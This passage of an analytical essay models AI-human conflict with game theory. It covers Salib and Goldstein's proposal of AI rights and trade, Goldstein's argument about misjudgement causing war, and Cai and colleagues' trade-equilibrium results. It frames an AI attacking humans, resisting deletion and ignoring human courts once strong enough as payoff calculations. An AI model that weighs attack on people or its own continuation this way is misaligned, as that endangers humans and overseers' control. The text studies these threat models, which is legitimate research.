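A law against deleting AIs could produce peace, but only if a one-sided attack is worth enough to the winner. In one version, humans can still make the AI work for them, but it gets 1,500 if it obeys and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient. That would leave them with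 less than 3,000, so no such law could produce peace. The AI might also expect humans to repeal the law, since every protection for the AI leaves humans with less.

Humans and AIs can both benefit from trade. For instance, humans might supply computing power in return for a cancer treatment, and a court could enforce that contract. But a court could not enforce a mutual promise not to destroy each other, because after a breach the victim would no longer exist to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on many small deals to make peace more valuable than victory.

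In the table, trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side to make peace worth more than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of just over 200 per period would be enough. But mutual attack would still be an equilibrium, because a side that kept the peace while the other attacked would get 0 instead of 1,000. If trade were worth 2,500, each side should keep the peace only if it thought the other was more than two thirds likely to do the same. If trade were worth 4,000, the threshold would fall to one third.

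That confidence may be hard to achieve. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that misjudgements and broken commitments are especially likely to cause war between AIs and humans. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot easily understand how AIs work, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information.

Peace through trade also requires humans to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think humans could have something to sell for a long time, even if AIs become better at every task. Suppose that in one hour an AI can produce 1,000 units of research or make 10 repairs, while a human can produce 1 unit of research or make 1 repair. For each repair it makes, the AI gives up 100 units of research. It would therefore gain by giving a human less than 100 units for a repair, and the human would gain by receiving more than 1.

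But if the AI could run another copy of itself for less than a human needs to live on, it might use the copy for repairs. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would do little good if humans ran out of tasks worth paying for. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves, partly because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies might no longer need peace with humans. In an oligopoly, other AIs may sell the same goods as humans for less. The rights they propose also depend on human courts, so trade would have to become valuable before the AIs were strong enough to ignore those courts.

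*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result about trade with the strongest AIs. In its model, a fixed amount of money circulates among people and AIs. Each person or AI spends the same fractions of its money every period on its own products and on those of others, and tries to maximize its long-run value per period.

Cai and colleagues prove that two agents trade in equilibrium only if both can at least double their value per dollar by trading. Suppose agent A gets 1 unit of value from each dollar it spends on its own products, and agent B spends all its money on A's products. If A never buys from B, A ends up with all the money. If A buys everything from B, it has only half the money on average, so B's products must give A at least 2 units of value per dollar to make up for the difference.

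They then consider two powerful AIs and two humans, where every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs never buy from the humans, so a human who kept buying from the AIs would eventually run out of money. In equilibrium, the humans therefore trade only with each other and get no benefit from the AIs' better products. In a similar result for three agents, the two weaker ones can trade with each other and do without the strongest.

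These results depend on a fixed value for each dollar spent. In an ordinary market, humans could lower their prices until the AIs found something worth buying. The model also covers only the very long run, although a human might spend some savings on a cure for cancer before then. It leaves out violence, so humans can keep their separate economy only because nobody takes their land or energy.

If the strongest AI bought nothing from humans, trade would give it no reason to leave them alone. A weaker AI might still buy from them and so have a reason to defend them, but it would have to be strong enough to do so.
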